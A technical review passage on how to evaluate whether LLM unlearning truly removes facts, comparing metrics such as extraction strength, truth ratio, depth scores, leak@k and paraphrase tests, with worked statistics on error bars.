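Suppose a removal pushes one token of a 20-token answer from first place to second. Exact memorisation falls to 0.95 wherever that token is, while extraction strength falls to 0.25 if it is the fifteenth token and to 0.70 if it is the sixth. In TOFU's answer about the crime writer from Chile, the name comes early and the rest mostly repeats the question, so a model that has lost the name could still have a high extraction strength.

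Like rank, both metrics miss any loss of probability that leaves the gold token in first place.

The comparison also includes probability, which here means the length-normalised probability of the reference answer, and paraphrased probability, which applies the same formula to a reworded answer. ROUGE measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the model's generated answer. The truth ratio compares a paraphrased correct answer with wrong ones. Dorna and colleagues use a version that runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the correct answer becomes more probable relative to the wrong ones.

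### Quantization and relearning

The second grade, robustness, measures whether a metric still indicates successful removal after a change to the model. Dorna and colleagues applied two changes, quantization and relearning, to about 400 unlearned models. Quantization stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, and the rounding can undo the small weight changes that unlearning made. Relearning trains the model on the target set again for one pass.

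Quantization adds no information about the target facts, so a score that rises afterwards suggests that the metric had missed something. Relearning does add information, and any model should improve. The group therefore compares the unlearned model's improvement with that of a never-learned model trained on the same material. If m is the metric's value before a change and m′ its value after, with higher values meaning more knowledge, the scores are

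Q = min(m/m′, 1) for quantization, and

R = min(Δ(never-learned)/Δ(unlearned), 1) for relearning, where Δ = m′ − m.

The group's printed formula for Q swaps the two values, so it would reward the increases it is meant to penalise. If quantization raises an unlearned model's score from 0.20 to 0.40, Q is 0.50. If relearning adds 0.20 to the never-learned model's score and 0.50 to the unlearned model's, R is 0.40.

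Overall robustness is the harmonic mean of Q and R. These are the results for the metrics described above and for one more, which compares the loss on the target facts with the loss on similar facts the model never saw.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
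| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Paraphrased probability | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Loss against held-out facts | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

Probability ranked the models in the wrong order in 18% of pairs, even though none of them had gone through unlearning. The likely reason, which also makes long answers hard to score in general, is that an answer's probability depends on its wording as well as on the fact it states. A model trained on the question format with wrong answers assigns high probability to the function words, while a model that learned the facts from a biography may assign low probability to the answer's wording.

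The loss against held-out facts supports this explanation. It uses the same token probabilities as the probability metric, but measures how often a target fact has a lower loss than a held-out one. Familiarity with the format lowers the loss on both kinds of fact, so its effect largely cancels, and faithfulness rises from 0.82 to 0.93. The effect of format cancels in a similar way in the truth ratio, because its right and wrong answers have a similar form. This is a good reason to report log probability relative to control facts, although the held-out comparison did worst of the seven metrics under quantization.

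Small gaps in the faithfulness column mean little because, with 30 models in each pool, the standard error of an area of 0.82 is about 0.05 by a standard approximation. The true uncertainty is probably larger, since many of the models share their training data.

Unlike faithfulness, the robustness scores also depend on the scale of the metric. Suppose quantization raises the probability of an answer from 0.001 to 0.003. Q is then 0.33, although hardly any user would notice the difference. The log probability moves from −6.9 to −5.8, a change of 16%. A truth ratio that rises from 0.40 to 0.42 has a Q of 0.95. Part of the low quantization score for probability may therefore come from dividing one very small number by another.

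The group excluded models that had lost more than 20% of their general usefulness, then kept only those that the metric under test classified as having lost the facts. This is a reasonable way to test a metric's positive results, but it complicates comparisons because each metric was tested on a different set of models. A strict metric leaves only the most thoroughly unlearned models, which may have less knowledge to recover.

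### A score based on activation patching

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, extended the comparison to 20 metrics and 150 unlearned models, again on TOFU and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. They also changed the formulas. Under the earlier ones, a score that falls after quantization counts as perfectly robust, even if it fell only because the rounding damaged the model's writing. Their versions penalise movement in either direction:

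Q = 1 − |m′ − m| / (|m′| + |m|), and

R = 1 − |Δ(unlearned) − Δ(never-learned)| / (|Δ(unlearned)| + |Δ(never-learned)|).

A rise from 0.20 to 0.40 and a fall from 0.40 to 0.20 now both give a Q of 0.67.

The new metric, the unlearning depth score, starts from a model that knows all the facts. The evaluator runs this model on a question and its correct answer, but at one layer replaces its internal activations with those of a never-learned model. The log probability of the words that state the fact then falls by some number of nats, A. The evaluator repeats the procedure with activations from the unlearned model and gets a fall of B. If unlearning removed the fact at that layer, B should be about as large as A. If the fact is still there, the knowledgeable model can use it, and B should be close to zero. The score for one fact is

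depth score = Σ A·min(max(B/A, 0), 1) / Σ A, summed over the layers where A exceeds 0.05 nats.

If A is 0.5 in one layer and 1.5 in another, and B is 0.1 and 1.2 in the same layers, the score is (0.1 + 1.2)/(0.5 + 1.5) = 0.65. A score of 0 means the fact is intact, and a score of 1 means patching in the unlearned model does at least as much damage as patching in the never-learned one.

Lee and colleagues checked the scale on models trained on part of the target set. A model trained without 10% of the target facts scored 0.153, and one trained without half of them scored 0.496. These scores are close to the shares of facts the models lacked, whereas raw perplexity is not calibrated in this way.

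| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth score | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 | 0.932 |
| Extraction strength | 0.891 | 0.970 | 0.770 | 0.859 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.817 | 0.984 | 0.605 | 0.750 |
| Truth ratio | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 | 0.379 |
| Probability | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.642 | 0.757 |
| Paraphrased probability | 0.707 | 0.853 | 0.899 | 0.875 |
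| ROUGE | 0.722 | 0.934 | 0.203 | 0.333 |

The depth score did best overall, but its inventors ran the test and used only one benchmark. Unlike most of the other metrics, it also uses a model that never learned the facts as its reference, which probably helps it identify other models without them. The inventors found that dropping the reference barely changes the ranking of the unlearned models (a rank correlation of 0.994), though the scores then lose their fixed scale. Because the formula caps each layer's ratio at 1, the depth score cannot distinguish a clean removal from one that overshoots, even though Kaleem found that overshooting is a common sign of suppression.

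Among the metrics that use only the model's output, extraction strength was again the best overall. Probability scored 0.924 for stability under quantization, compared with 0.60 in the earlier test. The new formula explains only some of the difference, since an increase that scored 0.60 under the old formula would score 0.75 under the new one. The choice of models may explain more. Dorna and colleagues tested quantization only on models unlearned with a low learning rate, where rounding is most likely to undo the unlearning.

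Both groups combine faithfulness and robustness with a harmonic mean, so that no metric can rank high on one of them alone. This only partly works, because a useless metric has a faithfulness of 0.5, not 0. Under the formulas of Lee and colleagues, a metric that gave every model the same number would have a robustness of 1 and an overall score of 0.67. The truth ratio scored lower, at 0.542, although it is far better at detecting the facts, so the separate faithfulness and robustness scores are more informative than the overall score.

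### Why the truth ratio did so well in a multimodal test

*Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of test to 13 metrics on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images and text. The truth ratio had the highest relearning score in this test, though it had one of the lowest on TOFU.

| Metric | Faithfulness: Dorna and colleagues | Faithfulness: Lee and colleagues | Faithfulness: Chen and colleagues | Relearning: Dorna and colleagues | Relearning: Lee and colleagues | Relearning: Chen and colleagues |
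|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| Loss against held-out facts | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

An obvious possible explanation is that the formulas differ. Chen and colleagues follow *OpenUnlearning* and treat only faster recovery as a warning sign, whereas Lee and colleagues also penalise slower recovery. But the truth ratio scored only 0.43 in *OpenUnlearning* itself. If the unlearned models had all behaved alike, that score would mean their truth ratio recovered about 2.3 times as fast as the never-learned model's.

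The formula also doesn't fully explain the further drop to 0.23. For any model that recovers faster than the never-learned one, the two-sided formula gives a higher score than the one-sided formula, so 0.43 would become about 0.60. The drop must come from models that moved too little or in the wrong direction, or from differences between the two collections of unlearned models.

The experimental setting probably affects the scores more than the metric's formula does. ROUGE also went from one of the worst relearning scores to one of the best, which suggests that relearning affected the generated answers differently in the multimodal experiment. The training material may be one cause. Relearning in the TOFU experiments used the whole target set, but Chen and colleagues describe relearning attacks in general as using related material that excludes the tested questions. If they used such material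 to test the metrics too, the unlearned models would have had less help in recovering the exact answers.

Alternatively, the truth ratio may have been stable because it was insensitive. It separated the multimodal models less well than the TOFU models, with a faithfulness of 0.81 instead of 0.95. Probability and the loss against held-out facts had lower relearning scores, which implies that some unlearned models recovered faster than the never-learned one by those measures. The truth ratio may not have detected this recovery, but this is uncertain because each metric was again used to select its own set of models.

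A Kolmogorov–Smirnov comparison between the distribution of the ratios for individual questions and that of a model that never learned the facts had a faithfulness of 0.991, the highest of the 13 metrics. Averaging the ratios evidently loses some of the information in them, although this comparison also benefits from having a reference model.

To settle the disagreement, someone would have to apply both formulas to the same models and publish each model's score before and after relearning. For now, a robustness grade seems to describe a metric in one experimental setting, so it would be unwise to choose or reject the truth ratio based on either result.

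### Multiple-choice and free-form answers

In the multimodal test, faithfulness also depended heavily on the form of the question. Accuracy on classification questions, where the model picks from given answers, had a faithfulness of only 0.604. Fill-in-the-blank questions did little better, at 0.626. When the model wrote its own answer, ROUGE reached 0.870 and BLEU, another measure of overlapping wording, reached 0.910.

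A faithfulness of 0.604 means that a model trained on the facts scored higher than a model without them in about 60% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. This fits Miao and colleagues' argument that a model can often work out a multiple-choice answer without knowing the fact. Low accuracy on such questions could still be informative, but similar accuracy in two models is weak evidence that they know the same facts.

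Classification accuracy nevertheless had a robustness of 0.954, which shows why robustness means little by itself. A score that hardly responds to whether a model has the facts is also unlikely to change much when the model regains them.

Free-form scoring has its own bias. Chen and colleagues note that measures of overlapping wording may depend on how closely the model's phrasing matches the reference. TOFU's long answers make this bias worse, which may be why ROUGE had lower faithfulness on TOFU than in the multimodal test.

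### Correlation before and after a stress test

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, tested perplexity, ROUGE, exact memorisation, extraction strength and a measure of how far the model's predictions had moved from the original ones. They scored unlearned models before and after a stress test, rather than using pools of models with and without the facts, and calculated the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores. The correlation is 1 if the later scores rise in a straight line with the earlier ones.

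The models were made from the base models Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B, using three sizes of target set and four unlearning methods. The four stress tests were prompts designed to get around refusals, trained readouts of the middle layers, relearning from a few examples, and replacing 5% of the tokens in each text with random ones.

Relearning disturbed the scores most. ROUGE was the least robust to it and extraction strength the most. Perplexity failed most clearly when Wang and colleagues read the answers from the middle layers. On the facts that the models were supposed to keep, perplexity at the output correlated negatively across models with perplexity in the middle layers. Under the refusal prompts and the random tokens, extraction strength and perplexity performed about equally well. Wang and colleagues recommend extraction strength, which the later TOFU comparisons also support among output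 metrics.

They put perplexity on a log scale to avoid numerical errors, so their result is about log perplexity. On the raw scale, a few very large values could have determined the correlation.

A high correlation between scores before and after a stress test does not guarantee that a metric detects remaining knowledge. If three models score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 before relearning and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 after it, the correlation is exactly 1, although all three have recovered much of what they seemed to have lost. The metric orders the models consistently, but it would have been wrong to conclude from the low first scores that any of them had lost the facts. The size of the base model would also correlate perfectly, because no stress test changes it, even though it is unrelated to the facts. Dorna and colleagues added faithfulness to their test because a good metric must detect the knowledge as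 well as resist change.

None of these four groups tested the gold token's rank in the full vocabulary as a metric. Exact memorisation and extraction strength depend on whether a token ranks first, but they don't distinguish second place from twenty-thousandth. The evidence on the other metrics comes from models with at most about 7 billion parameters, which mostly learned the test facts through fine-tuning, so it may not apply to larger models or to facts learned in pretraining. The missing test of rank would be easier to add, because Dorna and colleagues have released more than 450 of their models. Anyone could compute the mean log rank of the informative tokens in the same 60 models and check whether it separates the two pools better than probability does.

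## Facts that survive a bad score: sampling, rewording and inner layers

Suppose a removal leaves the gold token at rank 2 with a probability of 0.01. Greedy decoding never produces it, but 100 independent samples have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of containing it at least once. The bad score is accurate for one draw after one prompt, but whether the fact is gone also depends on the model's outputs over many draws and under other wordings, and on what its inner layers still compute.

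### How many samples an answer takes

If a single-token answer has probability p, it appears at least once in k independent samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The average number of samples needed to see it is 1/p, which is also its perplexity. An answer with a perplexity of 100 therefore takes 100 samples on average.

Tokens at the same rank can have very different chances of appearing in 100 samples. A token at rank 2 will almost certainly appear if its probability is 0.45, but has only about a 1% chance if its probability is 0.0001. A token at rank 30 can have a probability of 0.01, which gives it the same 63% chance as the token in the opening example. Rank does set an upper limit, because a token at rank r has a probability of at most 1/r. A token at rank 1,000 therefore has at most a 9.5% chance of appearing in 100 samples.

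Rank matters more when a program discards unlikely tokens before sampling. If it keeps only the 40 most probable tokens, an answer at rank 41 cannot appear, however often someone asks. Top-p sampling instead keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 0.2 and the top token has a probability above 0.2, the program keeps only that token.

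Temperature, another common setting, divides every logit by a constant before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.2, the ratio between two probabilities is raised to the fifth power, so an answer with probability 0.01, against a rival with 0.99, has about one chance in ten billion of being sampled. A tester who wants to predict leaks should therefore compute the answer's probability under the settings users will have.

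### Leak@k

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured how often sampling brings back answers that greedy decoding hides. Their measure is the expected best score among k sampled answers:

leak@k = E[max(S(1), …, S(k))], where S(i) is the score of the i-th answer, from 0 to 1.

If an answer scores 1 when it states the fact and 0 otherwise, leak@k is the chance that at least one of k answers states it. The group drew 200 answers per question and, when c of them leaked, estimated this chance as

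1 − C(200 − c, k) / C(200, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n.

This is the share of all possible sets of k answers that include a leak. With two leaks among the 200 answers, the share is 75% for k = 100. That is higher than 63%, but the estimates average 63% over many repetitions, because an answer with a true probability of 0.01 will sometimes appear only once in 200 draws or not at all.

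The group tested a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on TOFU's largest target set, Llama-2-7B on 100 questions about BBC news from the MUSE benchmark, and Zephyr-7B on the biology questions in WMDP. On TOFU, a separate language model judged whether each answer implied the reference answer. These are the leak rates at a temperature of 1 with no cutoff.

| Model | 1 sample | 8 samples | 128 samples |
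|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Never-learned | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| Gradient difference | 26.1% | 57.0% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| LoUK, a method that updates few parameters | 4.9% | 20.4% | 60.2% |
| RULE, the group's own method | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that existing methods give only an illusion of forgetting. The never-learned row weakens this conclusion considerably. A model that had never seen the facts stated 62% of them at least once in 128 attempts, presumably because many questions have few plausible answers. BLUR-NPO and LoUK leaked less than this model did. NPO leaked 74.5%, and the 12 percentage points above the never-learned model are better evidence of surviving knowledge than the full figure.

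Such guesses can arise when the question supplies most of the answer. One news question asked which number would replace bus route 666 to Hel in Poland, and a model that had never learned the fact gave the correct answer, 669, in one of its 64 samples.

Multiple-choice questions are even less suitable for repeated sampling. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 94% chance of picking the right one at least once in ten attempts.

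On TOFU, leak rates hardly rose with the number of samples when top-p was 0.2, even at a temperature of 1. Without a top-p cutoff, they rose even at a temperature of 0.2, which suggests that some of the correct answers were nearly as probable as the model's first choice.

### Why the average log probability is not enough

With NPO, some questions leaked more often than others. If every question had leaked in 20.6% of samples, eight samples would have exposed 84% of the facts and 128 would have exposed nearly all of them. The measured rates were 47.6% and 74.5%.

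Averaging log probabilities across facts can hide a fact that still leaks through sampling. Suppose two facts have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.000002 after one removal, and 0.001 each after another. The mean log probability is −6.9 nats after either removal. But in 100 samples per fact, the model almost certainly reveals the first fact after the first removal, while after the second it has a 9.5% chance of revealing each fact. Log probability predicts leaks through sampling only if the tester converts each fact's value into a leak rate before averaging.

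The log probability of a reference answer can underestimate a model's chance of stating a fact, because it covers only one wording and a sampled answer may use another. For a longer answer, the score may also hide a difficult first token, as in the Darwin example. Reisizadeh and colleagues looked at samples in which an unlearned model revealed that a driving test in Northern Ireland costs £45.50. After the pound sign, the first digit had an average probability of 0.18, but the later digits reached 0.86, so the first informative token should be scored separately. This example comes from only two such samples.

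### The same fact in other words

A fact's low probability after one prompt is weak evidence about its probability after other prompts. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, built a benchmark, UGBench, to test this. They applied 13 unlearning methods to two models, Phi-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, using TOFU, ZsRE (a set of short factual questions) and questions about Harry Potter. If the removed fact is that Prince William is a son of Prince Charles, UGBench may include a reworded question, one that uses Charles's full name, one about who William's father is, or one about the birthday of Charles's son.

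The group reports that unlearned models still recall paraphrased answers. After unlearning the smallest TOFU target set with six methods, models gave paraphrased answers average probabilities of 9.5% to 17.5% following the original questions and 10.3% to 17.9% following reworded ones. These figures alone do not show recall, because the group gives no such figure for a model that never learned the facts. In the nearest comparison in the benchmark, such a model gave the reference answers a probability of 15.5% on the reworded version of the same set, so a model without the facts might well score in the same range.

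The larger TOFU tests have another problem. The table gives the average length-normalised probability of the answers when the target set was 5% of TOFU.

| Llama-2-7B | Original target set | Reworded target set |
|---|---|---|
| Never-learned | 14.6% | 12.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 83.4% | 60.2% |
| NPO | 84.4% | 61.5% |
| Task vectors, which subtract a learned change in the weights | 78.7% | 59.8% |
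| PERMU, the group's own method | 39.0% | 31.6% |

Every method scored lower on the reworded set than on the original. The first three had removed very little, and a tester would have seen this from the log probability on the original questions. The results are therefore not examples of facts that seem lost in one wording and survive in another.

In one example, a model gave the wrong genre for an invented author after unlearning when asked what he was "most known for", but correctly answered "French literature" when asked for the genre in which he was "best recognized".

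The clearest gap is on indirect questions. In a test with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason in steps, the correct answers had average probabilities of 35% to 43% on both the target questions and their rewordings, but 55% to 59% on questions that require one further step, such as the one about the birthday. Without a never-learned model or the scores before unlearning, it is unclear how much of this gap was there from the start. In the tests with Phi-1.3B, however, a never-learned model gave the answers to such questions a probability of 19%, while the unlearned models gave them 68% to 95%. The unlearned models had evidently kept much of the information, although this result doesn't show how well they had forgotten the answers to the direct questions.

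### An earlier test with twenty candidates

An older experiment gives stronger evidence on rewording. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) used only facts that GPT-J already answered correctly. This avoids the doubt about the GPT-2 paraphrase test, in which the model hardly expressed the facts in the other wordings to begin with. The researchers removed one fact at a time with ROME, which edits the weights of a single layer.

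They count a deletion as failed if the correct answer is among B candidates that someone obtains from the model:

failure rate at B = (number of facts whose answer is among the B candidates) / (number of facts).

When the candidates are the B most probable tokens of one distribution, this is a rank threshold. With B = 20, the test is whether the gold token ranks 20th or better. Its weakness, as with any threshold, is that rank 20 counts as a failure and rank 21 as a success. In the rewording test, the candidates were sampled answers, so inclusion also depended on probability. An answer with a probability of 3.4% has an even chance of appearing in 20 samples.

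One version of the removal directly minimised the probability of the correct answer. On 587 facts from the CounterFact dataset, that probability fell by an average of 99.7% on the original prompt, which is a drop of about 5.8 nats in log probability if every fact lost the same share. But 22.8% of the correct answers still appeared among 20 candidates sampled after reworded prompts.

Adding reworded prompts to the removal procedure protected against those exact wordings but not against new ones, unless the edit was strong enough to damage other facts. A fall in rank or log probability on one prompt therefore doesn't show what happens on others, and a fall on several may not either. Evaluators can address this by measuring the scores on wordings that the removal procedure has not used and that the original model answered well.

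The 22.8% also needs a baseline. A list of 20 candidates can easily include the right country or language by chance, so even a model that never learned the facts would have a failure rate above zero.

### Reading an answer from a middle layer

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each position, each layer passes a list of numbers, called its state, to the next layer. The network's final step multiplies the last layer's state by a matrix to get the logits. The logit lens applies this step to a middle layer's state instead, which is possible because the states of all layers have the same length. Softmax then turns the resulting logits into a distribution over tokens, in which the gold token has a rank and a log probability, as it does at the output.

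An answer that ranks high in a middle layer and low at the output suggests that later layers suppress it. A low rank in a middle layer is weaker evidence that the layer lacks the answer. The logit lens applies the model's final step to that layer, but this step was trained on the last layer's output, so it may miss an answer held in a different form.

Patil and colleagues used this kind of reading to collect 20 candidates from the inner layers. The table compares failure rates for four versions of ROME removal on CounterFact.

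| What the removal trained the model to do | Answer found in inner layers | Answer found after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Give the correct answer a low probability | 22.2% | 22.8% |
| Produce a meaningless response | 36.8% | 29.0% |
| Produce a chosen wrong answer | 99.2% | 20.1% |
| Spread probability evenly at the output and in inner layers | 1.7% | 27.9% |

Training the model to give a wrong answer changed the output as intended, but the inner layers almost always still showed the correct answer. The last version nearly eliminated the correct answer from the inner layers, yet rewording the prompt still recovered it in more than a quarter of cases, so one test cannot replace the other. All four versions had changed the output on the original prompt almost as much as possible, so a low output score does not predict the result of either test.

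UGBench reports a similar layer analysis, in which the gold token's rank improved rapidly in the middle layers of models that had undergone gradient ascent. But Wang, Jing and colleagues add that the token still ranked high in the final layers, so checking its rank at the output would have revealed the problem without examining the inner layers.

### Looking for suppressed knowledge in the activations

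Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, tried to detect surviving knowledge without reading out an answer. For each question about a subject, they recorded a layer's state for the question and its answer, and again for a copy with the names replaced, so that "Harry Potter" became "Alex Ryden". They then subtracted the second state from the first. They expected the differences to point in similar directions if the model knew the subject and to scatter if it did not. One of their measures divides the questions into ten batches, takes the average direction of each, and computes

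scatter = 2 − 2c, where c is the average cosine between pairs of directions.

If all ten directions agree, the scatter is 0. If they are at right angles to one another, it is 2.

The scatter was lower for Harry Potter than for TOFU's invented authors in all ten models tested, by 1.20 on average. The size of the effect depended heavily on the procedure. The separation was 18.9 standard deviations at the layer that separated the two subjects best, 3.0 at a fixed depth four fifths of the way through the network, and 0.74 in a repeat with nine models, where it was not statistically significant.

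The variety of names in each set of questions may also affect the comparison. The Harry Potter questions share a few characters, and the procedure always replaces each name the same way. The 100 TOFU questions come from a pool of about 200 authors, each with a different replacement name. Even a model that knew neither subject might therefore show more scatter on TOFU. A fairer control would be an invented story with recurring characters.

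Peleg and colleagues then applied five unlearning methods to three models and three subjects. After gradient ascent on Llama-3-8B, the generated answers had no overlap with the reference answers, but the scatter was nearly the same as before. This similarity can't be seen in an output score, though it isn't certain that it means the facts are recoverable.

The group correlated its measures with the results of four recovery tests. More scatter went with less recovery when the prompt contained worked examples (a rank correlation of −0.51). In two of the other tests, higher values on related measures of dispersion went with more recovery (0.45 and 0.48). No measure correlated reliably with recovery in the fourth. The strongest correlation is hard to use because prompts with worked examples recovered almost nothing from any of the models.

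The method needs dozens of questions about one subject, so it cannot test a single fact. For now, its result is a possible warning sign to follow up with other tests.

### When making a fact hard to elicit is enough

Many removals do not have to pass all of these tests. A fact that remains in the middle layers does no harm to a publisher whose readers see only a chatbot's answers. For that purpose, RULE's leak rate of 4.1% in 128 samples is excellent. The rate is far below the 62.2% of the model that never learned the fact. Like other output scores lower than such a model's, this suggests that the fact was suppressed rather than removed, but the publisher may not mind.

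Patil and colleagues describe three situations in which a short list of candidates is already harmful: someone can check each guess, as with a password; someone can act on all the guesses at once, for example by writing to several e-mail addresses; or the person whose data it is wants assurance that nobody can obtain it. In the first situation, the number of guesses allowed sets a limit on the answer's log probability. If someone has 20 attempts and the acceptable risk is 1%, the answer's probability must stay below about 0.0005 (a log probability of −7.6 nats) on any wording they might try. Rank gives a comparable guarantee only if it is worse than about 2,000.

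Tests of the inner layers matter mainly when other people have the weights. Those people can also train the model further, and the results of such training are easy to misread. If an unlearned model answers correctly after further training on the removed facts, the training may simply have taught it those facts again. Robustness scores for metrics therefore use a model that never learned the facts as a comparison, and Kaleem scored only facts left out of the further training. On those held-out facts, the NPO models recovered more than new teaching alone can explain. A fall in rank or log probability does not by itself predict whether a fact will recover this way, since suppressed and missing facts can both score low.

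## How the number of facts tested changes the result

Most scores for fact removal are averages over a set of facts. If the set is small, a single fact can greatly change the average. A small set can also make an unlearned model look like one that never learned the facts, because there are too few facts to detect a difference.

### One fact out of ten

Suppose a model gives the gold token for each of ten facts a probability of 0.02, so the set's perplexity is 50. A removal then lowers one token's probability to 0.000001 and leaves the other nine unchanged. That token's log probability falls by 9.9 nats, which lowers the average over the set by 0.99 nats and raises the perplexity to 50·e^0.99 ≈ 135. The perplexity would be the same if all ten tokens had become 2.7 times less likely. In a set of 100 such facts, the same single loss would raise the perplexity only to 55.

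Suppose also that all ten tokens start at rank 5 and the affected one falls to rank 20,000.

| Summary of the ten facts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the set | 50 | 135 |
| Ordinary mean of the ten perplexities | 50 | 100,045 |
| Mean rank | 5 | 2,004.5 |
| Exponential of mean log rank | 5 | 11.5 |
| Median rank | 5 | 5 |

Neither the mean rank nor the median shows that exactly one fact changed, so it helps to also report the share of facts whose log probability fell by more than a chosen threshold. Here, 10% of the facts fell by more than 1 nat.

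A standard error would also expose the problem. Let d(i) be the number of nats that fact i lost, and d̄ the average over n facts. Since both scores belong to the same fact, the tester can work with the differences directly:

SE(d̄) = √[ Σ (d(i) − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ].

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this paired form for any two models that answer the same questions. In the example, the average loss and its standard error are both 0.99 nats, so the average is one standard error from zero. They would be equal however far the one fact's log probability fell, because a larger fall raises both by the same factor.

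The bootstrap gives an interval without assuming a bell-shaped distribution. The tester draws ten facts at random from the ten, allowing repeats, computes the average loss, and does this several thousand times. The middle 95% of these averages form the interval. In the example, 35% of the ten-fact samples miss the affected fact, and the interval runs from 0 to 3.0 nats, or from a perplexity of 50 to about 975.

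No formula can make up for facts that the tester never sampled. If the set had contained only the nine unaffected facts, the average loss and its standard error would both have been zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual error bars are too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. For example, the usual standard error for a share s of n facts is √[s(1 − s)/n], which is zero if none of 12 facts leaks after a removal. But a method that leaks 22% of facts would still show no leaks in a test of 12 about one time in twenty.

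### Target sets of 11 to 40 facts

One fact made up between 2.5% and 9% of each target set that Bayazit and colleagues used. Multiplying the average loss by the number of facts shows how few facts could have produced it. The 11 facts in the building set lost an average of 0.7 nats each, or 7.7 in total. One fact could account for the whole total if it fell from a probability of 0.05 to a uniform guess over GPT-2's vocabulary, a loss of about 7.8 nats. This is unlikely, because the training acted on every fact in the set, but the published average does not rule it out. The 12 facts in the magnitude set lost about 25 nats in total. At least three of them probably changed a good deal, because a fact can lose at most 10.8 nats before it drops below the uniform level, which the training loss did not favour.

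If a group wants to suppress only a specific set of facts and scores all of them, the choice of facts adds no sampling error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) allows this exception when only a specific set of questions matters. Someone who has to delete 40 facts about one person, for example, can list all 40 results. Sampling error still matters for the broader claim that a method works on facts of this kind, and for control facts, which represent everything else the model should keep.

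Because the facts in each set are related, they are weaker evidence for the broader claim than the same number of unrelated facts would be. Bayazit and colleagues built each set by starting from one concept and following its links for up to three steps, for example from "fruit" to "wine" to "champagne". The 19 facts in the location set have only seven different gold tokens, and the 36 in the fruit set have only 11 different subjects. If a mask makes the word "location" less probable everywhere, the model does worse on every fact with that gold token.

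Clustered standard errors take this into account. The tester puts related facts into a group c, such as all facts about one entity, and adds up their deviations before squaring:

SE(clustered) = (1/n) √[ Σ_c ( Σ_i (d(i) − d̄) )² ], where the inner sum runs over the facts i in group c.

If facts with the same gold token always moved by the same amount, the location set would provide about as much information as seven independent facts. Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions per passage. Different wordings of one fact also form a group, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of single paraphrases. An alternative is a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much the members of a group vary together. According to *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language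 Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), this model is only approximate when some groups are much more uniform than others.

Bayazit and colleagues attribute the lower starting perplexity of the control facts to the larger control set, which reduces the impact of outliers. An outlier does count for less among the 50 WordNet control facts, or the 606 from ConceptNet, than among 12 target facts. But a larger sample mainly makes an average steadier, and need not make it lower. The 5,455 ConceptNet control facts that the group used in training had a perplexity of 373.0, more than twice the 172.3 of the 606 held-out ones, so the contents of the sets probably matter more than their size.

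The unequal sizes do affect the comparison between target and control. These are different facts, so the tester cannot pair them, and the standard error of the extra loss on the target set is

√[ SE(target)² + SE(control)² ].

If losses on individual facts have a standard deviation of 2 nats, the mean loss has a standard error of 0.58 nats over 12 target facts and 0.28 over 50 control facts. The difference between the two means has a standard error of 0.64 nats, most of which comes from the target set.

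### A check on 363 questions

Bayazit and colleagues also tested whether a model without the masked weights could still learn a task that needs the target facts. They used CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday questions with five answer choices, and could link 363 of its 1,221 test questions to suitable ConceptNet facts. They trained a mask to suppress those facts in GPT-2 small, then fine-tuned the masked model on the benchmark's training questions in three ways: training only a new layer that picks the answer, adding small trainable matrices (LoRA), or training all the weights.

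If the full model has accuracy p(A) and the masked model p(B), the unpaired standard error of the difference is

√[ p(A)(1 − p(A))/n + p(B)(1 − p(B))/n ].

With LoRA, accuracy fell from 48.67% to 44.72%, with a standard error of about 3.7 percentage points. The table gives the corresponding 95% intervals. Its last column is calculated from the group's figures for all 1,221 questions and for the 363.

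| Fine-tuning | Fall on the 363 questions (points) | 95% interval | Change with a random mask | Fall on the other 858 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer layer only | 14.42 | 7.8 to 21.0 | −3.21 | 3.6 |
| LoRA | 3.95 | −3.3 to 11.2 | −1.75 | 2.2 |
| All weights | 3.60 | −3.6 to 10.8 | +2.39 | 5.8 |

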